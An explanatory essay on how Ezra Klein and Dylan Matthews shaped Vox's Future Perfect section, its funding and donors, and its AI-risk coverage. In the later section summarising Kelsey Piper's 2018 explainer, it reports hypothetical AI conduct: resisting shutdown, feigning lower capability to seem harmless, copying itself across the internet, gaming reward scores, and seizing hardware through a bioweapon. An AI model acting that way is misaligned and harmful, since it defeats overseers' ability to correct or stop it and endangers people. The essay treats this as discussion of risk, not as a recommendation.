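# Ezra Klein at Vox and the origins of Future Perfect's coverage of AI risk

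## Klein's role at Vox and his ideas about what news should cover

Ezra Klein is an American journalist who co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and edited it until September 2017. A year after he stepped down as editor, Vox opened Future Perfect, a section that covers global poverty, animal welfare, catastrophic risks and related subjects from a viewpoint inspired by effective altruism. Its writers, especially Kelsey Piper, later reported regularly on AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, as distinct from effects such as lost jobs or biased decisions. Klein helped to start the section, and he had complained for years about how newsrooms set their priorities. How much he shaped its AI coverage is harder to establish, because an editor can influence coverage through general ideas, money and hiring, work on particular articles, or his own interviews, and the evidence differs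 for each.

Effective altruism is a movement and way of thinking that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Klein introduced it to podcast listeners by pointing out that people who start by asking how to do the most good reach very different answers. Some favour well-tested programmes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, estimates that giving out bed nets against malaria, at about $5 a net, saves a life for every $3,000 to $5,000 spent. Others worry most about speculative threats, including AI. They reason that if future people count morally, and there could be an enormous number of them, even a slight cut in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, and longtermism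 is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority.

### Vox and explanatory journalism

Klein made his name as a political blogger and then ran Wonkblog, a policy blog at The Washington Post. He left the paper to found Vox with Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias, with funding from Vox Media, the company behind The Verge and SB Nation. In his announcement, quoted in Poynter's *Vox Media backs new Ezra Klein publication* in January 2014, Klein argued that journalists had become very good at reporting what was happening but were still poor at supplying the context. The job advertisements described the new publication as a cross between a news site and an encyclopedia. Poynter (2014) gives the example of Syria's civil war, where a report on the latest fighting would probably leave out what a newcomer most needed to know, the old enmity between Alawites and Sunnis.

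This approach, called explanatory journalism, gives readers the background of a story and does not assume they have followed the news. The press critic Jay Rosen explained its commercial logic in PressThink's *Keep me informed*, arguing that readers who can't understand the news because they lack background will come to rely on whoever provides it.

Klein's chosen tool was the card stack, a guide to a topic that the reporter on the beat would keep up to date indefinitely. He later told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice from an effective altruist viewpoint, that card stacks had been a core part of his plan for Vox and had not worked. Some did very well, and one on ISIS drew tens of millions of views. But they took a lot of work, and soon after the launch readers began to get their articles through Facebook, Google and Apple News. The card stacks were built for Vox's own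 pages and did not carry over to those platforms. Klein said that in many cases only about half of the readers were on Vox's site.

Explanatory journalism is mainly a theory of how to cover a subject, so a newsroom could explain Syria perfectly and never cover malaria. In January 2014, Dean Starkman noted in the Columbia Journalism Review that Klein wanted the new site to go beyond politics and policy, an early hint of a wider aim. Klein complained more fully about the news media's choice of subjects later.

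Klein was editor-in-chief from Vox's launch until 26 September 2017, when he handed the post to Lauren Williams, his executive editor for the previous nine months, and became editor-at-large. He wanted to return to reporting on current politics and to work directly on projects planned for 2018, as he explained in CNNMoney's *Lauren Williams named editor in chief of Vox*. His new job covered overall strategy, new initiatives and his own reporting, according to Washenko's *Vox announces new editor-in-chief as it expands podcasting, TV efforts*. He held it until he left for The New York Times, a move that became public on 20 November 2020 with Axios' *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox*.

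Klein was no longer editor-in-chief when Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018; Williams had been running the newsroom for more than a year. Nieman Lab's launch-day report, *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), presents the section as the work of Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, the senior policy editor, and does not mention Klein. This omission is weak evidence against a role for him, since new initiatives were part of his job and he later said he had worked with the Rockefeller Foundation on the first grant. But it does suggest that other people made the day-to-day decisions about articles.

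### How newsrooms choose their subjects

Klein gave his fullest account of news selection to 80,000 Hours in March 2021. He observed that people die of malaria every day and that an editor could put that on the front page every day. He said this doesn't happen because newsrooms follow no framework they would be willing to publish, and instead work from a mixture of judgments and habits, of which he described four.

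Editors weigh how important a story is and how interesting the audience will find it. Klein thought social media had given audience interest more weight, because outlets feel obliged to cover whatever everybody is talking about, however trivial. In an excerpt from his book *Why We're Polarized* (2020), he wrote that newsrooms subscribe to services such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are reading each article at any second and how they reached it. He argued that articles spread when sharing them lets readers show who they are and which side they are on, and that reporters who chase that response slowly change what they cover.

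Controversy also attracts coverage. It comes mostly from organised interests fighting over current issues, and people who will live a century from now cannot take part. Klein extended this criticism to technologists who pride themselves on taking the long view. When he gave the interview, many of them were putting their energy into arguing about whether Clubhouse, an audio chat app, was any good.

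The factor he stressed most was path dependence, his term for the tendency of newsrooms to keep covering subjects that already have reporters, experts and institutions attached to them. His main example set tax policy against AI. Tax has congressional committees, think tanks that publish reports, and lobbyists who talk to members of Congress, and all of them feed material to journalists. It acquired that apparatus for good reason, because there were periods when fights over the tax code were central to how the economy would perform. The apparatus stayed when the fights shrank to a few points on the top rate. AI in 2021 had almost nothing comparable. No committee in Congress dealt primarily with it, it was nobody's distinctive job in the executive branch, and the think tanks that studied it were a handful in the Bay Area and Oxford. Yet Klein was confident that AI would matter more over the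 next 10 or 15 years than marginal changes in taxation. (He meant AI as a whole, including work and regulation, more than the risk of catastrophe.)

Staffing creates the same inertia within newsrooms. Many reporters have covered Congress for years, but few have covered AI. It is hard to move the first reporter to a new beat, and a publication short of money is reluctant to take the risk.

Klein was speaking from his experience as a journalist, and when he asked rhetorically how many words American newspapers had devoted to taxes and how many to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, he offered no count. Future Perfect's experience gives some support to his claim that path dependence matters more than reader interest in the case of AI. In *Future Perfect*, a talk on the section's first year, Piper (2019) reported that articles on AI did fairly well with readers, while those on global health and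 development seldom reached anyone beyond the 10,000 or so people who read nearly everything the section published. Klein agreed that it was hard to interest Americans in global development. Lack of interest may therefore explain much of the shortage of malaria coverage, but it is a poor explanation for the shortage of AI coverage.

### Effective altruism as a second ranking

Path dependence gives an editor reason to distrust existing priorities but doesn't show which priorities would be better. Klein acknowledged this when he wondered aloud whether to give his own limited attention to AI, CRISPR, lab-grown meat or antibiotic resistance, and said he did not know.

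Effective altruism appealed to Klein because it had its own ranking of subjects. He told 80,000 Hours that this ranking differs from the one used in politics, even if nobody has written the whole list down. He wanted newsrooms to have people who worked explicitly from it, much as political reporters work from the political one. He did not always agree with the effective altruists' list, but his argument does not require him to. A list drawn up without reference to committees, lobbyists or the day's quarrels will include subjects that the usual process misses, and an editor can then argue about each of them. Klein himself asked effective altruists what they thought was important, checked whether he was covering it, and if he was not, asked himself whether he had a good excuse.

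Klein did not want a whole publication to print only the most important stories. He said such a paper would lose its readers, and that local newspapers had always relied on their sports pages to bring an audience to their reports on corruption. He was criticizing the part of news coverage that is presented as the important work.

He also did not expect to persuade colleagues by telling them that their priorities were wrong. In his view, path dependence ends when a new institution appears and competitors have to react to it. The easiest way to build one was inside an outlet that already had readers, lawyers and technical staff, as a section with its own editor and dedicated writers. Future Perfect fits that description closely. When Klein explained why he had wanted the section, he focused on farmed animals rather than AI. He is a vegan who considers their suffering a vast and neglected wrong,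 and he said this was part of the reason he had pushed for the section.

### What Klein said at the time

In the 2021 interview, Klein may well have made his old motives sound tidier, and closer to his listeners' own, than they had been. He had left Vox a few months earlier and had proposed the conversation himself, and part of it premiered at an effective altruism conference. His account can be checked against his earlier statements.

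In January 2017, when Klein was still Vox's editor-in-chief, he said in Nieman Lab's *Ezra Klein hopes Vox can change the fact…* (2017) that the news often "privileges the new over the important". He said the media also neglected important subjects that were far less political, and he looked forward to the day when Vox could push harder into them. He refused to name them because he didn't want to give away ideas. For the time being, Vox was hiring overwhelmingly to cover policy under Donald Trump.

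That is a recognisable forerunner of Future Perfect, which opened 21 months later. His examples, however, were all from politics. He said voters had heard all about Trump's tweets and Hillary Clinton's emails, and almost nothing about Trump's tax plan or Clinton's plan for pre-kindergarten. In 2017 he used tax policy as an example of an important subject that the press had neglected, and by 2021 he used it as an example of one that got too much attention. The two positions are compatible, since tax plans can matter more than tweets and less than AI, but he had moved from comparing policy with political theatre to comparing politics with everything else.

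By February 2020, Klein, still at Vox, had applied the criticism to his own founding idea for the site. In The Nation Thailand's *Journalist Ezra Klein* (2020), he acknowledged that explaining the news conflicts with covering what matters most, because a site that explains the news has to follow the news cycle, which Trump and social media were driving. He said journalists were working with an "incoherent definition" of newsworthiness and underrated how much of their power lay in choosing what to amplify. His 2021 argument was broadly the same, but in 2020 he was concerned with political manipulation. Neither the 2017 interview nor the 2020 one mentions effective altruism or AI.

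Piper told an audience in 2019 that when Klein and Matthews were both at The Washington Post, covering the finer points of Senate procedure, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important. Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important, they would write about nothing but malaria. Piper had heard the story from Matthews, and she thought the remark was an exaggeration. If the story is accurate, Matthews was raising the question behind Future Perfect before Vox existed, and Klein was answering with a practical objection.

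### How close Klein was to the movement

In a February interview, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Piper said that Klein and Matthews were "very sympathetic to effective altruism" and shared many of its interests. She went further in the October talk, counting Klein, Matthews and herself as effective altruists. As a colleague she was in a position to know, but she was also speaking to members of the movement, who would have been glad to hear it.

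Klein's own account fits the milder version. In October 2021, he told New York Times listeners that effective altruism had greatly influenced him over the past five or six years, so that influence began around 2015 or 2016, after Vox launched and before Future Perfect did. He had also given much of his charitable money through GiveWell. In the same remarks, he complained that effective altruists could make a show of being cold and take a narrow view of what makes a human life go well.

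He had made more specific objections earlier that year, when he told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists paid too much attention to what they could measure and then attached numbers to things nobody could measure. He liked *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but thought many readers would see its table of probabilities as firmer than the guesswork behind it. He also found that people in and around the movement would not listen to anyone who argued with visible emotion.

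He was warmer about longtermism and said he wanted to be its ally in public debate. But he rejected what he called "mathematical blackmail", the argument that because the future could hold so many people, any tiny improvement in its prospects must outweigh everything else. He replied that people do not understand well enough how to bring about such improvements, and he credited Matthews with the further point that money spent on children now might benefit the long-term future more than money spent on it directly. His example of a long-term threat that deserved far more effort was synthetic biological weapons, and he said the case for working on them did not depend on whether anyone would ever build a general artificial intelligence.

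## How Future Perfect was funded, staffed and run

Future Perfect grew out of a long-running argument between Klein and Dylan Matthews. In the section's first-anniversary newsletter, in October 2019, Matthews wrote that the section answered a question he and Klein, his "longtime editor", had debated for a while: what would they write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important things in the world, especially those few others covered? His account supports the outline of Piper's story about the two men arguing over malaria and Senate procedure at The Washington Post, although he mentioned neither malaria nor the Post.

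### The Rockefeller grant

By the summer of 2018, Vox had funding for Future Perfect. Piper, who did not yet work at Vox, first heard rumours of the project at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was spreading the news that the Rockefeller Foundation had agreed to pay for Vox journalism that stepped back from the news cycle. The foundation's spokesperson, Matt Herrick, told Nieman Lab that the grant was worth $380,000 over 14 months. According to Piper, it paid for a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat to write for the section full time.

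That is about $27,000 a month, which would not be much to pay the six people Nieman Lab named at the launch. Vox seems to have made up the difference, since Klein later told 80,000 Hours that the site's advertising revenue helped pay for Future Perfect.

Herrick explained the grant by saying that lifting as many people as possible out of poverty would take big ideas, that newly wealthy people and organisations were making big bets, and that Vox would explore the social impact of those efforts. Rockefeller gave no public sign that it wanted articles about AI risk. Herrick did not mention AI, and Nieman Lab's report does not mention it either.

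Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018 with Klein's interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty, and an article on epidemics by Ron Klain, who had coordinated the Obama administration's response to Ebola.

### Who started it

Klein has made the largest claim about his own role. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he had wanted to create Future Perfect and had worked with Rockefeller to get the seed funding. He was proud of its reporting on animal suffering. He credited that work to Matthews, Piper and their colleagues, but also called it "part of my legacy there". The interviewer had just praised the section as some of the most valuable reporting anywhere.

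Piper gave a different account in her October 2019 talk. She said that Matthews and Klein heard about the opportunity and "jumped on it", which suggests that the foundation's interest came first, while Klein's account suggests that he helped to create the opportunity. Both could be right, because a foundation can be open to ideas and still need persuading. Klein is the better witness on this point, as he says he took part in the talks and Piper had not yet joined Vox.

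Piper is a better source on what happened after the funding arrived. In February 2019 she told Wiblin and Harris that she was excited about Future Perfect largely because Matthews "sort of drove it". She had a stake in the section, since she worked with Matthews and, by October, was inviting effective altruists to help pay for a bigger team. But documents from the launch support her account. Nieman Lab named Matthews and Elbert Ventura as the section's leaders, and Matthews (2018) set out its mission as its lead writer in *Future perfect, explained*. Mother Jones' author page, *Dylan Matthews*, describes him as the section's head writer since 2018.

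Klein may be missing from Nieman Lab's report simply because the reporter didn't speak to him. The report quotes only Matthews and Herrick. The accounts are consistent if Klein helped to conceive the section and raise its first money, and Matthews then led it. None of them describes Klein as running it. Klein is the only source for his part in the fundraising, though it fits his duties as editor-at-large. Piper described him as Matthews's boss, so he may have kept more authority over his old colleagues than his title implied.

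### The team and its working rules

Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins were the first writers. Ventura, who joined as an editor, led the section with Matthews. Byrd Pinkerton produced the podcast, and Sammy Fries, the engagement manager, coordinated the newsletter. By February 2019 Piper counted only herself and Matthews as writers, with Sigal Samuel about to join from The Atlantic.

Before joining Future Perfect, Piper had run Stanford's effective altruism group as a student, blogged for years as The Unit of Caring, and led the writing team at Triplebyte, a technology company. She told Wiblin and Harris that she took the job for effective altruist reasons, as one of the best ways she could improve the world. She was not sure that an AI department at another outlet would do any good if the outlet didn't look to hire people with a background in effective altruism.

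That remark shows how the section could lean towards the movement's priorities without instructions from anybody. Piper said that Rockefeller had given very little editorial direction and had wanted more coverage that was not tied to the news cycle. Her account counts against the idea that the foundation dictated the articles, but it is much weaker evidence that the coverage was neutral, since a writer who already believes that AI risk is among the world's most important problems does not need a donor to suggest the subject.

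The editor had a good deal of power in the daily routine. On most days Piper sent him about three ideas, and he chose the one or two that excited him most. She trusted his judgment of what Vox's audience would like and which ideas would make solid stories. She looked for ideas in effective altruist forums and Facebook groups, in news about big philanthropists such as Gates and Jeff Bezos, and in new research. She said that questions that confused people in the movement often made good articles, so the section drew directly on the movement's internal conversation. She did not name the editor, who was probably Ventura, and Klein has no part in the routine she described.

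Future Perfect also had no page-view targets, unlike many of Vox's departments. Piper still wanted people to read her work, but the section's survival did not depend on traffic. At the October 2019 talk, the moderator asked whether Future Perfect's traffic could have supported it without grants. Piper replied that Vox had planned to keep the writers even then, but that they would probably have dropped some of the less popular stories and written more about AI and plant-based meat. On her account, the grants chiefly protected articles about global development. The AI coverage depended on grants to get writers hired, but it might have continued afterwards without that funding.

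Neither Vox nor the effective altruism movement wanted "effective altruism" in the section's name. Piper explained that effective altruists did not want a news section to represent them to readers who knew nothing else about them. Vox wanted a journalistic project and did not intend to choose articles purely by how much good they would do. The separation was supposed to leave room for criticism. Piper said Future Perfect would send donors to GiveWell for as long as GiveWell deserved it, but would cover the charity evaluator in detail if it turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. She admitted that many people still associated Future Perfect with effective altruism. Vox encouraged this by calling Future Perfect an "effective-altruism-inspired section" on her author page, *Kelsey Piper*.

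Klein criticized how foundations usually pay for journalism and preferred sections like Future Perfect, which he called "institutions inside institutions". Foundations often fund a fixed batch of work, such as 15 articles in The Atlantic on the racial wealth gap, an example he invented. Such a project can become the fifth item on each reporter's list, something to finish because the partnership requires it. A dedicated section has time to show that a neglected subject can work, and the host publication may then decide to build on it.

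Klein expected philanthropy to matter less over time. Foundations such as Ford have paid for reporting on poverty and inequality, but outlets also assign those subjects to ordinary economics reporters because editors now consider them part of responsible coverage. He hoped competitors would one day use their advertising income to cover Future Perfect's subjects. In 2021 he thought the section had so far changed other journalism less than Vox's explanatory style had.

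### The first year

By October 2019 Future Perfect had three writers, a twice-weekly newsletter, and two finished seasons of its podcast. The second season was about how donors shape the movements they fund, for better and sometimes for worse. Piper said the usual pace was three or four articles a week, and sometimes five, apparently for each writer. Her article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days.

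In the anniversary newsletter, Matthews listed the AI coverage by Piper and Samuel among the section's successes, along with articles on microfinance and on preventing suicides by pesticide. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that such pieces would have appeared without Future Perfect. He regretted writing too little about animal welfare and not learning enough about domestic politics in China and India. He did not say that AI had received too much or too little attention.

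The best measure of Future Perfect's practical effect comes from GiveWell, which asks donors why they gave. Piper reported that donors who cited Vox had given about $250,000 in 2018. She thought the true figure was probably much higher, because some people skip the question and others give directly to the charities GiveWell recommends. She did not credit all of it to Future Perfect, which existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year, though those weeks included November and December, when most donations arrive. Articles about effective altruism that Matthews wrote for Vox before the section opened could also have prompted some of the gifts.

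Even if the section accounted for only part of the $250,000, that is a respectable return on a $380,000 grant. But the figure doesn't show the effect of the AI coverage, because GiveWell's recommended charities work mainly on global health and poverty. Piper had no comparable figure for AI. She hoped that coverage might help by drawing attention to the subject, but said she was very unsure of this.

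### Later donors

Rockefeller did not renew its grant. Piper said the foundation was not especially unhappy, but that Future Perfect had been a departure from its normal work. The section looked for other funders, but Piper said it would probably refuse grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism or directly from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, because readers, and possibly the writers themselves, might then doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought.

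The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Future Perfect lists the major donors after Rockefeller as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. The Animal Charity Evaluators grant fits awkwardly with the limit Piper had described. The organisation evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates global health charities, and Piper had interviewed its staff for an article on which kinds of animal advocacy work. That article came out before the donation, so the money cannot have bought it. But Future Perfect had accepted a grant from an organisation whose judgments its writers reported, which raises the same worry about readers' trust.

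AI Business lists a James McClave of the company Infotech among the investors in the $124 million first funding round of Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. If he is the McClave who had earlier donated to Future Perfect, he acquired a financial interest in a company that its AI writers would have to cover. Anthropic was founded in 2021, more than two years after Future Perfect opened, so an interest in the company cannot explain why the section took up AI risk. It could matter for later articles, especially any that compared Anthropic with its rivals.

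The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million second funding round, according to Fortune (2022), and his FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a good deal of AI safety research. In August 2022, almost two years after Klein left Vox, Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, gave Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023.

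Future Perfect disclosed the grant while Bankman-Fried was still in good standing. The disclosure appeared in an August 2022 article, in the same passage that put his fortune at $12.8 billion. The Intercept, which had taken $500,000 from the same foundation, later admitted that it should have disclosed this in a November article that mentioned him.

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and Piper then interviewed him by direct message. His dismissive remarks about ethics greatly damaged him and the movement, as *The New Yorker* recounted in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*. The interview shows that Piper did not treat him gently because of his grant. But it was a fairly easy test of independence, because a bankrupt donor has no more grants to withhold. An unflattering investigation of a donor who was still giving money would be stronger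 evidence.

Vox put the project on hold. In an article quoted in Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*, Matthews explained that giving the money back was complicated because nobody could be sure it would reach the people who had lost their savings. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported on 20 December that ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that had received $5 million, had decided to return its money. A day earlier, a Vox spokesperson had told Defector that the section had spent $14,000 before the news broke and would give the rest to a restitution fund if one was created. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got From Disgraced FTX…* also reported the promise, which covered $186,000.

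### The dispute over donor influence

Defector's article objected more broadly that news organisations had come to depend on very rich people for survival, and it called for closer attention to how their money shapes the agenda. It rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had bought loyalty or influenced coverage. Radio Free's *How Vox's new Silicon Valley-funded 'Abundance' vertical aligns with Silicon Valley's political priorities* (2025) later raised a similar objection to the site's new section on growth, which John Arnold's foundation pays for entirely. It counted Arnold among the "AI boosters" with an interest in faster energy construction.

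Vox says its donors have no influence over what it publishes. Matthews wrote that under the terms of the Bankman-Fried grant, as with all its grants, Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence. Vox (2026) also says in its ethics guidelines that philanthropic support does not affect that independence.

Nothing in Future Perfect's record contradicts this as a claim about particular articles. But it does not answer Defector's objection, which is about the choice of subjects, and Klein more or less conceded that funding influences that choice. He warned funders that they could not dictate conclusions. Someone might pay for reporting on AI and get a writer who decided that AI risk was overstated, and he thought that this "can and should happen". Yet he recommended such grants because they would lead to more coverage of the right things.

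## How the AI risk articles were made and what they argued

In August 2015, while Klein was editor-in-chief, Vox published an article on AI risk by Dylan Matthews, who became Future Perfect's lead writer three years later. Matthews thought the effective altruism movement was making a mistake by turning towards AI, and effective altruists were still discussing his article in 2026.

### Matthews's objection in 2015

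Matthews had just spent a weekend at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, which he described in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He later recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he had thought of effective altruism as a movement about bed nets and farm animals, and was taken aback that most people there wanted to talk about AI. The main panel featured Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit.

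Much of Matthews's argument was about arithmetic. Attendees told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than any progress against poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", a line reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021). He imagined a wizard who offers to prevent extinction with a spell that costs $10. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but on the attendees' reasoning you should pay him. Matthews also doubted that anyone could tell a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the first is worth 10³⁷ lives on average and the second is worth a hundred, so the whole case depends on a probability that nobody knows. Klein made much the same complaint six years later, when he objected to "mathematical blackmail".

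Matthews also questioned the movement's motives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes him as writing that its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". He thought computer science graduates had persuaded one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world, and added that such research might bring the danger closer.

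Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered him in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed more diversity, and they called it indefensible to dismiss poor people's suffering, as some attendees had by describing global poverty as a "rounding error". But they said that people who focused on AI were a minority. Just before the AI panel, the conference had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy.

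Other effective altruists disputed Matthews's arithmetic. They said he had given reasons to be unsure whether dangerous AI was possible, but that this uncertainty didn't justify putting the chance of doing useful work at one in a quadrillion. They also thought the charge of self-interest was too broad. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued in his 2019 interview with Piper, published by Wiblin and Harris, that if critics dismiss worried experts as biased and worried members of the public as uninformed, nobody's worry can ever count.

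These replies are good, but they don't refute all of the article. Matthews was right that some attendees used a bad argument. But his objection doesn't apply to anyone who thinks AI has a sizeable chance of killing people alive today, because they don't need that argument.

Klein was Matthews's longtime editor and may have worked on the article, but Matthews does not say that he did. Either way, the article is some evidence against the view that Klein was already steering Vox towards alarm about AI.

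### How Piper's explainer came about

Future Perfect took the opposite line almost from the start. On 2 November 2018, less than three weeks after the section opened, Piper published *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*. The headline used Musk's name to attract readers, and the line under it read that the risk "isn't just a weird worry of Elon Musk". Piper made her full argument in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, published on 21 December.

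Piper told Wiblin and Harris that her editor had started by writing down about ten questions, such as whether people could just turn the machine off. He was standing in for a clever reader who knew only that effective altruists worried about AI. Piper had several weeks to write the article, which ran to more than 5,000 words, and she and her editor spent several more revising it. At the time, she normally aimed to publish a story every working day. The article appeared less than ten weeks after the section opened, so they must have begun almost at once.

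The unnamed editor was probably Ventura. The launch announcement, *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, lists no other editor on the team. Klein is unlikely, since Piper named him elsewhere in the interview and had no obvious reason to withhold his name here.

She did credit him with something broader. She said that even the best reporter ends up confined to subjects her editors understand, unless those editors are willing to leave their comfort zone. She felt lucky that Vox had Klein and Matthews, and thought this was "pretty key" to what Future Perfect could do. This account, from the section's main AI writer, shows that Klein had real influence in making room for the coverage, but it does not show who chose or shaped the articles.

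### The argument of the explainer

Piper cut the list to nine questions and answered them. She began by distinguishing narrow AI, which beats people at one well-defined task, from general AI, which would outperform people in many fields and did not yet exist. Narrow AI was becoming less narrow, because researchers who had once written separate rules for vision, chess and language could now use the same learning methods for all three.

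These systems were already going wrong. A program told to get a high score in a video game will hack the scoring system if it can. A program that predicts which convicts will reoffend learns from the records of a biased justice system, so its predictions are likely to be biased too. Piper cited Rosie Campbell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who saw such cases as small versions of the main worry about general AI, the gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want from it.

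Piper acknowledged that researchers were far from building a machine as intelligent as a person. In 2018, they did not know how to build a system that could read a book and retain an understanding of it, an example that soon became outdated. But a shortage of computing power had held the field back for most of its history, and the cost of computing was falling about tenfold every ten years. She also described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at engineering builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one.

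To explain how AI could kill everyone, Piper described a system with the harmless goal of estimating some number with high confidence. More computing hardware would raise its confidence, so it releases a biological weapon and takes all the hardware in the world. She supported this hypothetical with real cases that Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, had collected. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump and measured how far their feet rose from the ground, but they got tall poles that did flips. In another, a program scored nearly a million points through a bug that the researchers could not explain.

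She then set out the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, become more efficient and resist shutdown, even if nobody programs it to do so. For example, a chess program that aims to win has a reason to stop people turning it off during a game, because it can't win once it is off.

She used the same reasoning to answer the question about the off switch. A capable enough system could predict that people would turn it off if it made them nervous, so it would try to seem harmless, and might even pretend to be less able than it was. With internet access, it could copy itself to other machines. Greater intelligence would not make it kind, since it could understand human values and still pursue whatever goal its training had produced. And even if one laboratory took every precaution, the least cautious one would still put the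 world at risk.

Piper estimated that around 50 people were working full time on technical AI safety. She compared this to a world in which almost all climate researchers dealt with current droughts and fires while a tiny team planned for the future. She concluded that, whether or not humanity should be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework".

### From small failures to large ones

Piper's argument depends mostly on the step from cheating at games to catastrophe. For that step, she preferred the simple argument that engineers already use techniques that fail in visible ways, and that if they scale up the techniques they will scale up the failures. Many people who worried about AI relied instead on a hard takeoff, a sudden leap from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Piper thought a hard takeoff quite likely, and her article includes recursive self-improvement,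 the usual mechanism for one. But she told Wiblin and Harris that the case for safety work did not depend on a hard takeoff, and that many readers found the idea complicated or "sketchy".

If advanced AI grows out of existing methods, researchers can study its faults in the systems they already have, which also helps answer the sceptics who said general AI was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it. Piper's argument therefore depends on a prediction that advanced AI will come from existing methods. That prediction looks right so far, because deep learning, the method behind the advances she described, has scaled much further than most computer scientists expected.

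The weak point in this argument is that companies have every reason to fix a product that cheats, so a fault that shows up in a game may be gone by the time anyone builds something powerful. Piper's best answer is that a capable system might hide its faults, but in 2018 she had only Omohundro's reasoning to support this and no real case of a system doing it. That was enough to justify research but far too little for a confident forecast of disaster, and she did not make one.

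Piper claimed too much when she wrote that most experts in AI considered it a much larger extinction risk than climate change. Her reason was that people who study existential risk, a different group from AI researchers, doubt that climate change will wipe out humanity. Those doubts about climate change don't show what AI researchers think of AI.

The article helped persuade Matthews, the head of the section, to accept the AI cause he had publicly doubted, and he announced on Twitter that he had changed his mind. According to Piper, he found the argument about scaling up failures compelling and had not seen it before. She thought he had always been closer to her position than his public scepticism implied, since he already believed that many problems deserve some resources and needed only a clearer picture of the worry. Her account of how he changed his mind does not involve Klein.

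### Other articles and the dangers of publicity

Piper covered AI from several angles. *An AI helped us write this article*, from early 2019, was about GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. She also wrote about a survey in which people in Silicon Valley were less worried about AI than the general public. She found this useful because she often heard that AI risk was a Silicon Valley fantasy. She covered self-driving cars too, but told Wiblin and Harris that exploiting people's fear of road accidents to win support for AI safety would be misleading, because the two problems are different. In October 2019, she announced an article on Stuart Russell's new book about AI.

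Piper and Matthews attached probabilities to their forecasts in *16 big predictions about 2019* so that readers could check them. Piper gave a 50% chance of an impressive advance in AI that year. She counted the forecast as correct within weeks, when DeepMind released a program that played the strategy game StarCraft, but admitted she had struggled to define what would qualify. She was 90% confident that fully autonomous cars would not be commercially available by the end of the year.

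She hoped the coverage would help mainly by changing how people react when a friend or relative goes to work on AI safety. People who had read about the problem might be glad that somebody was working on it, rather than think of "that weird Silicon Valley apocalypse cult thing". She was not sure that more detailed articles would achieve much beyond that general approval.

Piper was also aware that publicity could do harm. Wiblin raised the possibility that warnings about the power of AI would make companies and governments race to build it. Piper said she tried to make the subject "as un-sexy as possible". She avoided presenting AI as the technology that would end death and colonise the galaxy, and stressed that anyone who built it carelessly would suffer along with everybody else.

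By October, Piper had another worry, which she described to an audience of effective altruists. Readers might come away with a simple story in which technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. She believed that any developer, including a government or a non-profit, would run into technical problems that could produce bad results even under rules that seemed very conservative, but this was harder to explain. If the public accepted the simple story, campaigners might use up its goodwill on the wrong measures. She asked effective altruists to email her when an article seemed likely to cause problems.

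Because of that request, a critic might say that the section was arguing a movement's case. The critic could also point to the explainer, in which Piper disclosed that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to MIRI, one of the organisations it described. The EA Handbook (2020), the movement's introductory reading course, included the article in its chapter on AI in November 2020. When Wiblin asked Piper what she had done to make the article persuasive, she readily listed her methods.

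Piper gave the sceptics space, citing the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had written that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. But she soon quoted LeCun's view that people should design precautions even against an unlikely and distant danger, which partly supported her case. The article can fairly be called advocacy, though she did not hide the opposing view or her own interest.

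### The coverage after Klein left

Klein left Vox for The New York Times in late 2020, after which he could have had no direct part in Vox's AI articles. Neither Piper nor Matthews describes him as commissioning, editing or promoting any of them before he left.

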